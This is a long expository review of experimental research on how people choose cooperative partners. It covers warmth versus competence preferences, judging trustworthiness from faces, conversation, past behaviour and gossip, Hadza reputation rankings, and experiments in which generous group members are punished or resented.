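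Leaving a partner is usually easier when the players are strangers. Participants in Arai's experiment, for example, could ask for a new partner without losing any points. People often put up with a good deal of bad behaviour from a spouse or business partner before leaving, so experiments among strangers probably overstate how quickly people abandon an untrustworthy partner in such relationships. The experiments may be a better guide to how people choose someone they can easily replace, such as a plumber.

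Experimenters also set up the second game so that cooperation is profitable for both players. This is a fair way to test whether people can recognise a good partner when they need one, but it does not measure how often that need arises.

Perhaps the most artificial feature of these games is the record of past behaviour. The experimenter tells choosers exactly what each candidate did, at no charge, and candidates cannot hide or falsify their history. In *Know Thy Neighbor*, players had to pay for information about one another, and this could reduce cooperation even though they were free to change partners. Players who save money by not checking a candidate's record do not reward that candidate's good conduct. Outside the laboratory, people must spend time learning about a prospective partner, and much of what they learn comes from others who may be mistaken or have reasons to lie.

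## What people look for in a partner

Choosers in most of these games wanted a partner who would share, and the experimenters told them who had shared before. Outside the laboratory, a candidate may be honest but slow, or brilliant but unreliable, and people have to decide which quality matters more. Psychologists group such qualities into warmth and competence. Warmth covers signs that someone is willing to benefit others, including friendliness and trustworthiness, while competence covers signs that they are able to, such as skill and intelligence.

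Warmth is only a loose guide to trustworthiness, because charming people can be dishonest. *Multiple Reputations* (de La Trobe, Brown and Walasek, 2024) describes research that divides warmth into sociability, which makes people pleasant company, and morality, which includes honesty and sincerity. Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014) found that people's overall impressions of someone depended more on moral character than on sociability. Many experiments on partner choice don't separate the two and instead measure generosity or kindness, which involve both.

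### Ratings and rankings

In 2007 Cottrell, Neuberg and Li asked people what they wanted in many kinds of partner, including romantic partners, employees and study partners. According to *Task affordances affect partner preferences* (Matej Hrkalovic, Li and colleagues, 2025), participants rated trustworthiness and cooperativeness as highly important in every relationship. Intelligence and knowledge mattered more in some relationships, such as employment, than in others.

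*Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions*, by Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues, reviews studies in which people valued willingness to help above the ability to help. The studies covered friends, roommates, romantic partners, business partners and work teams. The evidence on leaders is more mixed. The student groups in Hardy and Van Vugt's experiment usually chose their biggest contributor as leader, but Dhaliwal and colleagues cite findings that people defer to the skilled and are more likely to obey those who display their wealth.

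The rankings are better evidence of what people think they want than of whom they will choose. Dhaliwal and colleagues point out that people who claim to want nice friends may pass over nice people for meaner ones who are popular or attractive, and that people may keep working with a highly objectionable colleague who is talented enough. Huang and others found that people's stated preferences predicted which friends they chose from written profiles, but predicted their choices less well once they had met the candidates.

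### Willing partners against able ones

In 2016, Raihani and Barclay tested these preferences by making people choose between richer, stingy partners and poorer, fairer ones. Suppose one candidate has $100 and gives away $10, while another has $10 and gives away $5. The first gives more money, but the second gives a larger share. Dhaliwal and colleagues report that in studies like this, many participants (sometimes a majority, sometimes a large minority) chose the person who gave the larger share, even when they knew they would probably earn less.

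Eisenbruch and Roney (2017) used a game in which partners had conflicting interests and differed in how much they could produce. People still cared more about warmth than about productivity. One proposed explanation is that, among our ancestors, potential partners differed more in willingness than in ability. If every hunter in a camp brings home between 8 and 10 kilos of meat, but some share half and others share nothing, you gain much more by picking a generous hunter than by picking the best one. This fits McNamara's model, in which being choosy helps only when candidates differ, but nobody can now measure how much ancestral partners differed.

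In both of these games, a partner could gain at the chooser's expense. When two people want the same outcome, neither is tempted to cheat, so competence should count for more. Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues tested this with two tasks. The trust task was a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which money grew by a fifth when one partner gave it to the other. In the competence task, partners shared a pot and each had to solve a puzzle. They divided the whole pot if both succeeded, divided half of it if only one did, and lost it all if both failed.

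In the first study, 246 people designed an ideal partner for either a competence task or a trust task by dividing a budget of coins among ten traits. Those preparing for the competence task gave competence about 22 percentage points more of their budget than trustworthiness. Those preparing for the trust task spent more on trustworthiness than the other group did, but only 2 points more than they spent on competence, a difference that was not statistically significant. So people wanted a competent partner even for the trust task, where competence could earn them little.

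Some participants may have misunderstood the task. The researchers kept anyone who answered at least one of three comprehension questions correctly, and people in the trust task rated its emphasis on competence at 3.65 out of 5. The list of traits may also have favoured competence, because it described competence with four words (intelligent, resourceful, creative and rational) and trustworthiness with only two (trustworthy and honest).

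When another 225 people later had to name the single most essential trait, more named trustworthiness for the trust task and competence for the competence task. Participants in the last two studies read descriptions of several candidates and picked one. They favoured candidates who seemed both warm and competent, but warmth counted for more in the trust task and competence for more in the competence task. People who valued a trait highly were more likely to pick a candidate who seemed to have it. However, they were choosing from written descriptions, and Huang's research also found that stated preferences predict choices in that setting.

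People also backed such preferences with money in a trust game run by de La Trobe and colleagues. Each of 100 senders had 50 pence to send to a receiver. Senders knew only whether the receiver had earlier scored low, medium or high on how many number puzzles they solved and on how much of the winnings they shared with a stranger. Skill at puzzles had no bearing on how much a receiver would return.

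Senders gave an average of 27.6 pence to the most helpful receivers and 13.6 to the least helpful. Competence made less difference. The best puzzle-solvers got 22.3 pence and the worst got 17.9. Being good at puzzles earned the most helpful receivers about 7 pence more but the least helpful only about 2 pence more, so skill did little to make up for a bad reputation.

In a later experiment, the money unlocked puzzles for the receiver to solve, and the two players split the earnings equally. Senders then relied mainly on competence, and a reputation for helpfulness did not make up for a lack of skill. Whatever the task, they preferred receivers who scored high on both traits. Trustworthiness should therefore be most advantageous when a partner could profit by cheating, and less so when a contract or a common goal has already removed the temptation.

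Signs of ability can also affect how people treat strangers when they haven't been asked to choose a partner. In *Evidence of partner choice heuristics in a one-shot bargaining game* (Eisenbruch, Grillot and colleagues, 2016), 88 male students played the ultimatum game with 83 other men they knew only from photographs. Players were more generous to men whom separate raters had judged healthier (a correlation of .79), more productive (.70) and more prosocial (.56). They did this even though it reduced their earnings and they would play each man only once.

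These correlations are so high partly because they compare each man's average rating with how players treated him on average, which removes the noise in individual decisions. Raters also tended to see the same men as healthy, attractive, productive and kind, so it is hard to tell which impression the players were responding to.

### What a choice of partner says about the chooser

People may benefit from choosing a willing partner over an able one, even when the able partner would be more profitable. Dhaliwal and colleagues suggest that this choice improves the chooser's own reputation, because cheats have little reason to make it.

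Their model uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which *b* is again the benefit of a partner's cooperation and *c* the cost of cooperating in return. The able partner provides a larger benefit but is less committed, so the partnership is expected to last fewer rounds, *n*. With *w* for the willing partner and *a* for the able one, a cooperator does better with the willing partner if

*n*(*w*) × (*b*(*w*) − *c*) > *n*(*a*) × (*b*(*a*) − *c*)

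Suppose the able partner provides 4 points a round for two rounds, the willing partner provides 3 points a round for four rounds, and a cooperator gives up 1 point a round. As in earlier examples, a cheat collects the benefit only once.

| Chooser | Total from the able partner | Total from the willing partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 6 | 8 |
| Cheat | 4 | 3 |

A cheat should always choose the able partner, so anyone who chooses the willing one is probably a cooperator. But someone who chooses the able partner isn't necessarily a cheat. If the willing partner stayed for fewer than three rounds, cooperators would also prefer the able partner, and their choice wouldn't distinguish them from cheats.

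The researchers tested the idea in nine experiments. Observers judged people who chose willing partners to be more moral and were more likely to want them as partners. Even participants who picked the able partner for themselves preferred others who had picked the willing one. This good reputation was at least partly deserved, since people who valued willingness gave more in a dictator game and scored lower on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. But giving money away is only partial evidence of trustworthiness. The results also suggest why people might exaggerate how much they value kindness when a researcher asks them to rank traits.

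### Acts that earn trust

Observers consider why people help as well as how much. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014), players first chose between a generous and a mean split in a dictator game. Only some knew that a trust game would follow and that their choice might matter in it. Trusters found generosity more persuasive when the giver had not known about the trust game and the experimenters vouched for the choice than when it could have been strategic or a lie.

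Trusters had good reason to be cautious. When players could describe their earlier choice without proof, those who had been mean lied about it and then betrayed the people who trusted them.

Someone who helps without first working out what they would give up seems less likely to be acting strategically. In 2016, Jillian Jordan and colleagues studied this in experiments. In one, players could check exactly how much helping would cost them before deciding, and in another, the researchers timed their decisions. They reported that people calculated less when others could see how they decided, that observers trusted uncalculating helpers more, and that these helpers were more trustworthy than those who calculated.

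*Cooperate Without Looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) had already modelled why such a preference would make sense. In the model, one player can check how much they would lose by cooperating, and the other decides whether to continue the relationship. Suppose a friend's help is worth 1 point to you on nine occasions out of ten. On the tenth, helping would require a large sacrifice from the friend, and you lose 20 points if they let you down. A friend who checks the size of the sacrifice first will help nine times and then fail you, leaving you 11 points worse off than if you had never relied on them.

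Jordan's work has since had a mixed record. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 experiments published in PNAS between 2015 and 2018, and 14 succeeded. They chose 24 of the experiments because traders in a betting market thought them the most or least likely to succeed, and drew the other two, one of them Jordan's, at random. The repeat of Jordan's experiment had 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original, but did not find the effect. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also records the attempt as a failure.

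Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one result from each paper, so their failed replication does not refute everything that Jordan and colleagues reported. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* describes five further experiments in which helping without considering the personal cost again signaled trustworthiness. People who punished others without considering the cost to themselves did not benefit in the same way.

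People can also win trust by refusing to make exceptions to a moral rule. In 2016 Everett, Pizarro and Crockett had participants judge people by their answers to a dilemma in which killing one person would save several. Across five studies, participants preferred partners who rejected the killing, thought them more trustworthy and trusted them with more money in games, though this doesn't show that such partners would return more. One possible reason for the preference is that someone who will break a rule against killing for a good enough result might also break a promise for one.

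*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models when observers should ignore excuses. In the model, people decide whether to contribute to a joint effort, and some have a good reason not to. As in Lie-Panis and Hilbe's model, a sacrifice can reveal patience, and so earn trust, even if it benefits nobody. Observers who doubt someone's loyalty may demand a sacrifice even if that person claims a legitimate excuse. The model is about cooperation and loyalty, so it supports the preference for people who reject the killing, but only by analogy.

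How people respond to unfair treatment also affects their reputation. In *Why we don't always punish*, Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019) had 200 participants play a game in which someone proposed an unfair division of a dollar, such as keeping 90 cents and offering 10. The victim, or a third party acting for the victim, could accept the division, raise the victim's payment to match the proposer's, cut the proposer's payment, or reject the division so that both got nothing. Participants then chose partners for a trust game, knowing only which response each candidate had favoured.

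Each type of candidate competed against every other type, so a type with no advantage would have won half of its contests. Victims who had chosen compensation, which raised their own payment from 10 cents to 90 at no expense to the proposer, won 80 per cent. Those who had rejected the division, giving up 10 cents to punish unfairness, won 11 per cent. Participants evidently preferred someone who had avoided harming others, even if that person had also profited.

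Third parties who compensated the victim did about as well, winning 82 per cent of their contests. Victims who accepted an unfair division won 73 per cent of theirs, but third parties who accepted one won only 45 per cent, presumably because people more readily admire those who overlook a wrong to themselves than those who overlook a wrong to somebody else.

The experiment ended before anyone played the trust game, so it cannot show whether the compensators would have deserved the trust. Batistoni's experiment is better evidence on that point, because third parties who spent more to help victims also returned more as trustees. Holzmeister's project did not retest Heffner and FeldmanHall's experiment or the studies of moral dilemmas.

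### Infants and children

If natural selection gave people a preference for helpful partners, that preference might appear before children have had much chance to learn it. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported in 2007 that six-month-old infants preferred the helper to the hinderer in a hill-climbing scene that researchers later adapted for bonobos. The finding became well known as evidence that moral judgement starts early.

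The ManyBabies project repeated the test in 37 laboratories and did not replicate the earlier finding that infants prefer helpful characters. Of the infants who saw one character help or hinder another, 49 per cent chose the helper, about what would be expected by chance. Infants may still notice helpfulness in ways that this test misses, but the original result is no longer good evidence for an inborn preference.

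Grueneisen, Török and colleagues (2024), in *Young children's adaptive partner choice in cooperation and competition contexts*, list other signs of early preferences. Infants of 13 to 17 months favoured people who had divided things equally, and from about age two, children were more willing to help someone who had meant to share toys with them. These preferences need not involve judging who would make a good partner. A child may simply come to like someone they see sharing, and would then choose that person as readily for a race as for a picnic.

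To test whether children judge how useful a partner would be or just pick someone they like, Grueneisen and colleagues introduced children aged four to seven to three imaginary partners, one fast, one knowledgeable and one generous. The children picked teammates for a ball-collecting contest and a quiz, and someone to receive a gift and decide how much of it to share with them. In other rounds they picked rivals, and it was better to avoid whoever had the useful quality. In the first experiment, with 69 children, six- and seven-year-olds chose the partner with the relevant quality 61 per cent of the time as a teammate and 31 per cent as a rival. Younger children made no clear distinction.

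A second experiment, with 120 children and only two candidates at a time, found the distinction in five-year-olds but not in four-year-olds. The youngest children had not yet learned to match a partner to a task. Poor memory does not explain their choices, because they remembered which partner had which quality. However, none of the three qualities was reliability, and a child who picks a fast runner for a race may not yet know to pick someone who keeps promises when a partner could cheat.

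Generosity was the exception to the pattern in the second experiment. A third child would watch the participant and the rival share something, then pick one of them for a fun activity, so a stingy rival would have made the participant look better. Yet even the older children tended to choose the generous rival. They may have understood that a generous person is good to have on your side before they understood that people can compete over generosity. That would fit the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, in which eight-year-olds competed to seem generous and five-year-olds did not.

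## How accurately people judge who is trustworthy

Most people want a trustworthy partner, but this preference rewards trustworthy people only if others can tell who is trustworthy. If choosers are easily fooled, the best partnerships go to whoever seems trustworthy. Choosers may have only a face or a short conversation to go on, or they may know what someone did in the past, firsthand or through gossip.

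### Faces

People readily act on a stranger's looks. *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues, 2012) reports that players in trust games gave 42 per cent more money to people with trustworthy-looking faces. The advantage fell to 6 per cent when players also had information about past behaviour.

Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, tested whether this confidence in looks is justified. They photographed 31 people in Zurich who had been trustees in a trust game. Trusters could send a trustee 10 francs, which became 30. The trustees returned 6.78 francs on average, so trusters who sent money lost some of it on average. But trustees differed widely, and nine never returned anything.

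Another 131 students then decided which trustees to trust, and 56 of them saw the original photographs. Those 56 sent money more often to people whose faces they considered trustworthy, but their decisions were unrelated to how much the trustees returned. They earned an average of 257 francs over 31 decisions each. Choosing at random would have earned them 260 francs, and never trusting anybody would have earned them 310.

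People may trust a stranger because distrust seems rude, so the researchers also paid 266 students to predict how much each trustee would return. The students' predictions were no better, whether the photographs showed the whole head or only the face.

The students tended to make the same mistakes. A face's average rating across the group predicted whether individual students would trust that person. For the other 75 students, Jaeger and colleagues used software to alter the photographs. The odds of trusting someone were 2.7 times as high when the face was altered to look more trustworthy as when the same face was altered to look less so. A cheat with a trustworthy-looking face can therefore expect one stranger after another to trust him, and someone unsure about him won't learn much by asking another stranger's opinion.

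Thirty-one faces from one university are a small sample. Several earlier studies had put accuracy at about 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but some reused the same photographs or selected those that people had previously judged most accurately. Foo, Sutherland and colleagues pooled the research in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (2022) and found modest accuracy, which they describe as "unlikely to be of practical utility". Even if faces reveal a little about trustworthiness, that hardly justifies sending someone 42 per cent more money because of their face.

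### A short conversation

Frank's theory that having a conscience can benefit a person requires people to judge trustworthiness better than this when they meet. In 1993, Frank, Gilovich and Regan had strangers talk for half an hour in groups of three. The strangers knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other and were free to make promises about it. After talking, they predicted each other's choices and were right more often than chance would explain.

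Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar experiments in *We can see inside*. Players in the first predicted whether their partners would cooperate no better than chance, but those in the other two did better. The researchers then combined their results with those of Frank's experiment and two other replications. Across all six, the odds that a player would predict cooperation were 2.2 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected.

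Judges who identified each type correctly about 60 per cent of the time would produce roughly this result. Allowing for the margin of error, the figure could be from about 54 to 65 per cent, and the experiments differed considerably. The researchers left out players who openly said they would defect, whose partners always predicted their choice correctly.

A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time does only slightly better than someone who picks at random. Suppose 80 out of 100 candidates are trustworthy. She correctly judges 48 of the 80 to be trustworthy, but also judges 8 of the other 20 to be trustworthy. Of the 56 people she judges trustworthy, 48 really are, or about 86 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if she had picked at random. A judge who was right 90 per cent of the time would raise this to 97 per cent.

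Her judgement also gives candidates only a modest reason to be trustworthy. A trustworthy candidate has a 60 per cent chance of passing, and an untrustworthy one has a 40 per cent chance. If passing is worth 10 points, trustworthy candidates gain an extra 2 points on average, before subtracting anything they lose by being trustworthy. With the more accurate judge, they would gain an extra 8.

People do worse when they do not know what they will have to predict. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat for ten minutes in groups of three, without telling them that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. The students guessed their partners' choices correctly 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given 108. About 87 per cent of the guesses matched what the guesser had just done to that partner, perhaps partly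 because the students had to make their own choice first. Over 90 per cent of players treated both partners the same way, so there was a consistent tendency to detect.

Other people watched the conversations on video. Viewers who knew about the game beforehand also guessed at chance levels. Those who did not know were right 228 times out of 409, compared with 210 expected by chance. The difference fell just short of statistical significance and came entirely from viewers judging the opposite sex, a pattern the researchers had not predicted. Unlike the students judging faces, people who guessed the same player's choice agreed with one another no more than expected by chance.

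Body language didn't help either. DeSteno and colleagues found that people who crossed their arms, leaned back and touched their hands or face more often were less generous in a later game. But in the conversations that Manson and colleagues recorded, these gestures predicted neither what players did nor what others expected of them.

Frank's players may have done better because they could discuss the game, ask each other for promises and listen for signs of a lie. This seems a more likely explanation than the length of the conversation, because two of the other successful experiments also allowed only ten minutes. Predicting whether a player will keep a promise to cooperate is also closer to judging trustworthiness than predicting a stranger's choice after small talk. An employer may therefore learn more about an applicant by discussing the job than by making small talk.

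### Past behaviour

A person's past behaviour can be a better guide to their trustworthiness than the impression they make. In the panel of American online workers that Frei and colleagues followed, choices in the prisoner's dilemma made two years apart correlated at .33. If half of the players cooperate each time, a person's earlier choice correctly predicts the later one about 67 per cent of the time. By this measure, a single choice from two years earlier is more informative than half an hour of conversation. A record of several choices should be a more accurate guide than a single one.

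Knowing someone personally does not always help as much. The friends and relatives in McAuliffe's study had known the players for far longer than half an hour, but their ratings were only weakly related to how much the players returned as trustees. In one of the prisoner's dilemma experiments that Sparks and colleagues reanalysed, the few players who already knew each other predicted every choice correctly. In the first experiment that Sparks and colleagues ran themselves, acquaintances were right 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent expected by chance.

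People's past behaviour may also predict their future behaviour less well in some societies than in others. In *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation*, Smith (2019) analysed public goods games that the Hadza of northern Tanzania played for sticks of honey in four years between 2010 and 2016. Researchers could compare a person's contribution with what the same person gave on the previous visit in 143 cases. They found no relationship, and the margin of error was small enough that a link as strong as the American one is unlikely.

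The contributions of other people in the camp were a better guide to how much a person gave. A person gave about half a stick more for each extra stick their campmates gave on average. The Hadza move often, and on average only 22 per cent of someone's campmates still lived with them at the next visit. Someone who chose a campmate for past generosity might therefore learn more about that person's previous camp than about the person.

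Smith mentions a similar result from the Tsimane of Bolivia, but that study followed only 12 people. Part of the contrast between the Hadza and Western panels may come from a difference in method, since the Hadza played with different campmates each time, whereas people in Western panels usually face the same anonymous situation again.

### Gossip

People choosing a partner often know about that person's past only through gossip. Giardini, Vilone and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, tested the honesty of such reports in an experiment with 160 students in Valencia. In each session, 16 students played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. They then had five minutes to send messages saying whether another player cooperated. Each message began with either "I know that" or "Someone told me that".

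After another ten rounds in new groups and more gossip, two randomly selected leaders picked teams for a final game with higher returns. In half the sessions, only the team that contributed more was paid for this game, so leaders had a strong reason to look for cooperators.

Of the messages that began "I know that", 62 per cent were true and 22 per cent were false. In the rest, the sender had never played with the person concerned. So when senders had first-hand knowledge, about three-quarters of these messages were true. Messages that began "Someone told me that" were false 39 per cent of the time. Giardini and colleagues suggest that people use this phrase when lying because it lets them avoid responsibility.

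Cooperators' messages were honest more often than defectors' messages. The researchers' estimates imply that about 53 per cent of messages were true when the sender had contributed nothing and roughly 73 per cent when the sender had contributed everything. But contributions explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in honesty, and the link was clear only when the final teams competed for payment.

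Giardini and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that cooperators benefit when leaders can identify them, while defectors benefit when nobody knows what to believe. The evidence about defectors is weaker, because players who contributed less did not send a significantly larger share of false messages across the whole experiment.

Even accurate gossip describes only past behaviour. If a report is right three-quarters of the time and past behaviour predicts the next choice 67 per cent of the time, a listener who relies on the report will predict that choice correctly about 58 per cent of the time, which is about as well as people do after a conversation.

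Hearing from more people can make judgements of trustworthiness more accurate if those people form their opinions independently. If each of 101 people has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if all 101 are repeating one person's story, they are no more reliable than that person. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) describes evidence that people find gossip more credible when it comes from several independent sources, and that they consider the speaker's relationship to the person being discussed.

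How well people can check a story depends on whom they know. In a close-knit group, people can easily ask someone else, but that person may have heard the story from the same source. Contacts in separate circles are more likely to have independent information. Someone who is the only link between two circles can control what each hears about the other. People are unlikely to criticise someone to that person's friends, so a cheat's friends may be the last to find out. For reasons like these, one circle may admire a person whom another distrusts.

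Gossip can still support cooperation when much of it is wrong. Giardini and colleagues cite an experiment by Peters and Fonseca in which competition doubled the number of lies but had no notable effect on trust. They also describe simulations in which gossip and partner choice drove out cheats, even though cheats began as half of the population and messages were unreliable. These results concern the group as a whole, which may remain cooperative while some of its honest members have undeserved bad reputations.

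### When people who live together disagree

Hadza adults live in small camps and depend on one another for food, so they should have many chances to learn who is honest. For *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers Disagree on Perceptions of Moral Character* (2020), Smith and Apicella had 94 people in 12 camps rank photographs of their campmates. They asked who shared the most food, worked the hardest, told the fewest lies and had the best heart, which the Hadza seem to equate with being a good person. They also asked who was the best hunter. Two people refused to rank honesty, saying that everyone in their camp was a liar.

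On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement in the median camp was 0.19 for honesty, generosity and good heart, 0.25 for hard work and 0.40 for hunting. Random rankings would score about 0.13 in a camp with eight judges. Smith estimates that in a camp of this size, two people's rankings would correlate at only about 0.04 for honesty and 0.03 for generosity, compared with 0.23 for hunting. But in American studies, independent observers agree on who has good moral character.

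The Hadza largely agreed that generous, hard-working people have good hearts. They disagreed about which campmates were generous and hard-working, and about how much honesty matters. Some gave the more honest campmates lower rankings for good heart.

Smith suspects that the Hadza differ little in lasting moral character, perhaps because strong norms make everyone share. This fits the finding that their contributions in the honey game did not persist. The rankings could also be too crude to pick up real differences, but they did reveal agreement about hunting skill, which is hard to judge. Hunters usually hunt alone and come home with nothing on most days, and anthropologists need 200 to 600 days of records to estimate a man's skill reliably. People may also be consistently generous to some campmates and selfish to others, in which case judges could disagree about a person even if each is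 right about how that person treats them.

Any of these explanations except crude measurement would be a problem for models that assume everyone shares the same view of a person's reputation. Takács and colleagues report that theorists have found eight rules for assigning such shared reputations that can sustain cooperation despite occasional errors. Under these rules, Anna can refuse to help Ben without harming her own reputation if he has a bad one. But if opinions of Ben are as loosely related as the Hadza rankings, an onlooker is almost as likely to think well of him as badly. Many onlookers will then blame Anna for a refusal that she considers justified. A generous person will also be unable to rely on having a good reputation, because some campmates will think well of them and others will not.

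Partner choice can work without a shared reputation, since people can leave anyone who treats them badly. If the Hadza treat particular campmates consistently, a person could still gain by being loyal to a few of them. But if their behaviour depends mostly on the camp they are living in, even first-hand experience will be a poor guide to how someone will behave after the next move. Smith suggests repeating the rankings over time. If the same judges kept their opinions for years while still disagreeing with each other, that would suggest that the Hadza have lasting dispositions towards particular people.

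## Experiments in which generous people are resented or punished

People can suffer for having a good reputation, even when they deserve it. In some experiments, some people wanted to expel the most generous member of their group or paid to harm them. According to the theory of partner choice, generosity attracts partners, so it is not obvious why anyone would do this.

### Punishment in 16 cities

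In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and every token put into the group project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. The students played ten rounds of this game, and ten more in which they could punish one another after seeing what everyone had contributed. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, who did not learn who had punished them.

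Players in every city punished people who contributed less than they did. Some also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders.

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for some of the cities.

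| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students contributed less in the rounds with punishment in cities where antisocial punishment was harsher (rank correlation −.90). Antisocial punishment probably wasn't the only cause, because students in these cities already contributed less in the first of these rounds, before anyone had been punished. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. With only 16 groups of students, it is hard to tell which of the many differences between these countries mattered.

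In most cities, players who contributed more received less antisocial punishment, so the results do not show that the most generous players fared worst. Antisocial punishment includes cases where both players contributed the same amount, such as 10 tokens each. According to The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*, about 20 per cent of all punishment in studies of this kind falls on the most cooperative members of a group.

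Some antisocial punishment is revenge. Players did more of it if others had punished them in the previous round, and this effect was clear in seven of the cities. They could not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Players seeking revenge were therefore targeting someone they believed had punished them, and could mistakenly hit a generous person who had never punished anyone.

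Envy of other people's money is a less likely motive for punishing generous people. *Punishment*, a review of such experiments, reports that punishers often react more to differences in earnings than to cheating. But in a public goods game, the highest contributor has the least money in the group before any punishment. Punishing that person makes sense only for someone who wants to get further ahead, since each token spent on punishment widens the gap by two.

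### Making others look bad

In *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, Parks and Stone (2010) set out to study how groups treat people who abuse a shared resource, and were surprised to find that students also wanted to expel members who gave a lot and took little. According to Live Science's *Moochers and Do-Gooders Both Shunned, Study Finds*, each of 104 students believed they were in a group of five, but a computer played the other four members. Members could put some of their 10 points into a bank, which doubled the total, and then withdraw up to a quarter of it. Three of the computer's players made moderate choices, while the fourth was often either greedy or very generous.

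When the researchers asked which members should stay, the generous member was as unpopular as the greedy one. According to Washington State University, where Parks worked, most students did not want to work with the generous member again.

Two further studies ruled out the possibility that students thought this person was confused or unpredictable. In a fourth study, the researchers asked students for their reasons. Nearly two-thirds of the answers were about how others compared with this person, such as "He makes us all look bad". In about a third, students objected that this person behaved differently from everyone else. Only a few students suspected that this person planned to take more later.

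The students were rejecting a generous member whose points made them better off. But they had little to lose, because their own points bought only tickets in a lottery for food coupons, and they did not have to pay to say they wanted someone out of the group.

Kraft's *Generosity Can Breed Contempt* describes an experiment with 310 volunteers and simulated group members, in which people turned against both those who gave least and those who gave most. This result fits either of the main reasons Parks and Stone's students gave, because the biggest giver in a group stands out and also sets a standard that others fail to meet.

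*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* found, as its title indicates, that players in a prisoner's dilemma experiment punished defection rather than deviation from the majority. This is some evidence against the idea that people simply punish anyone who is different, which predicts that they would punish defectors less and cooperators more when most people defect. However, players in a prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect, so none could be unusually generous.

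### Pulling down a rival

Partner choice gives people a reason to attack generous rivals. Choosers compare candidates, so a candidate can improve their chances either by giving more or by making someone else give less. Suppose one of the two farmers outbidding each other for a $10 partnership could discredit his rival for $1, perhaps by hinting that the rival's gifts to the village feast were bribes. He might then win with a gift of only $2 and keep a profit of $7. Sabotage becomes more tempting as the gains from being chosen increase. A theory that predicts competition in generosity should therefore also predict some sabotage.

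Pleasant and Barclay (2018) tested this prediction in *Why hate the good guy?*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *“You’re Making Us Look Bad!”*, groups of four played five rounds of a public goods game in which contributions were doubled. After each round, players could anonymously spend $1 to take $3 from someone else. Half of the groups also had an observer, who watched each round and then chose one member for a trust game in which the observer was the truster and the chosen member could earn more.

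Groups with an observer had more antisocial punishment than groups without one. Contributions rose over the five rounds only in the groups without an observer. Pleasant and Barclay report that differences in contributions, in the punishment of low contributors or in confusion about the game could not explain the extra antisocial punishment.

In Barclay and Willer's earlier experiment, the prospect of being chosen as a partner made players more generous, but those players could only give. When players could also harm their rivals, competition for partners no longer raised contributions.

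Attacking a rival was not an obvious way to make money in this game. Suppose a rival gives $4 more than you do. If you give another $4 to match them, you are only $2 worse off, because half of it comes back to you from the pot. If you get the rival to give $4 less, you also lose $2 from your share of the pot, and you pay at least $1 for the punishment. Attacking is better only if the rival would otherwise respond to your larger gift with an even larger one, or if you cannot afford to match them.

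Competition for partners cannot be the whole explanation either, because neither the players in the 16 cities nor Parks and Stone's students had a partner to compete for. They may have reacted out of habit, because in everyday life a generous colleague is often a rival.

### Suspicion of motives

People may also turn against a generous person because they suspect a selfish motive. Trusters in Gambetta and Przepiorka's games gave less credit for generosity that could have been strategic. In some studies, people think worse of a self-interested helper than of someone who did not help at all, an effect George Newman and Daylian Cain called "tainted altruism" in 2014.

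Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated two of their experiments with 501 Americans. Some participants read about a shop owner who donated millions to a children's hospital because the publicity would bring in customers. Others read that he had spent the money on advertising for the same reason. On a nine-point scale that combined ethics, approval and liking, the donor scored 5.28 and the advertiser 6.76.

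The result reversed when the story mentioned what else the man could have done with the money. The donor scored 6.56 when the story added that he could have bought advertising instead, and the advertiser scored 5.58 when it added that he could have given the money to charity. Without these reminders, people apparently compared the donor with someone whose motives were purely unselfish, but did not hold the advertiser to that standard.

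*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) proposes that people apply these different standards because they reserve praise and trust for those who make a sacrifice to help. A helper who secretly profits therefore seems to be claiming an unearned reward. In one experiment, participants read about Andy, who volunteered only to impress a woman named Kim. They rated him as less moral if he volunteered at a homeless shelter (4.63 out of 9) than at a coffee shop (5.33). If he told Kim his motive beforehand, the ratings were almost identical (5.07 and 5.09), so admitting his motive removed the penalty but earned him no credit for helping homeless people.

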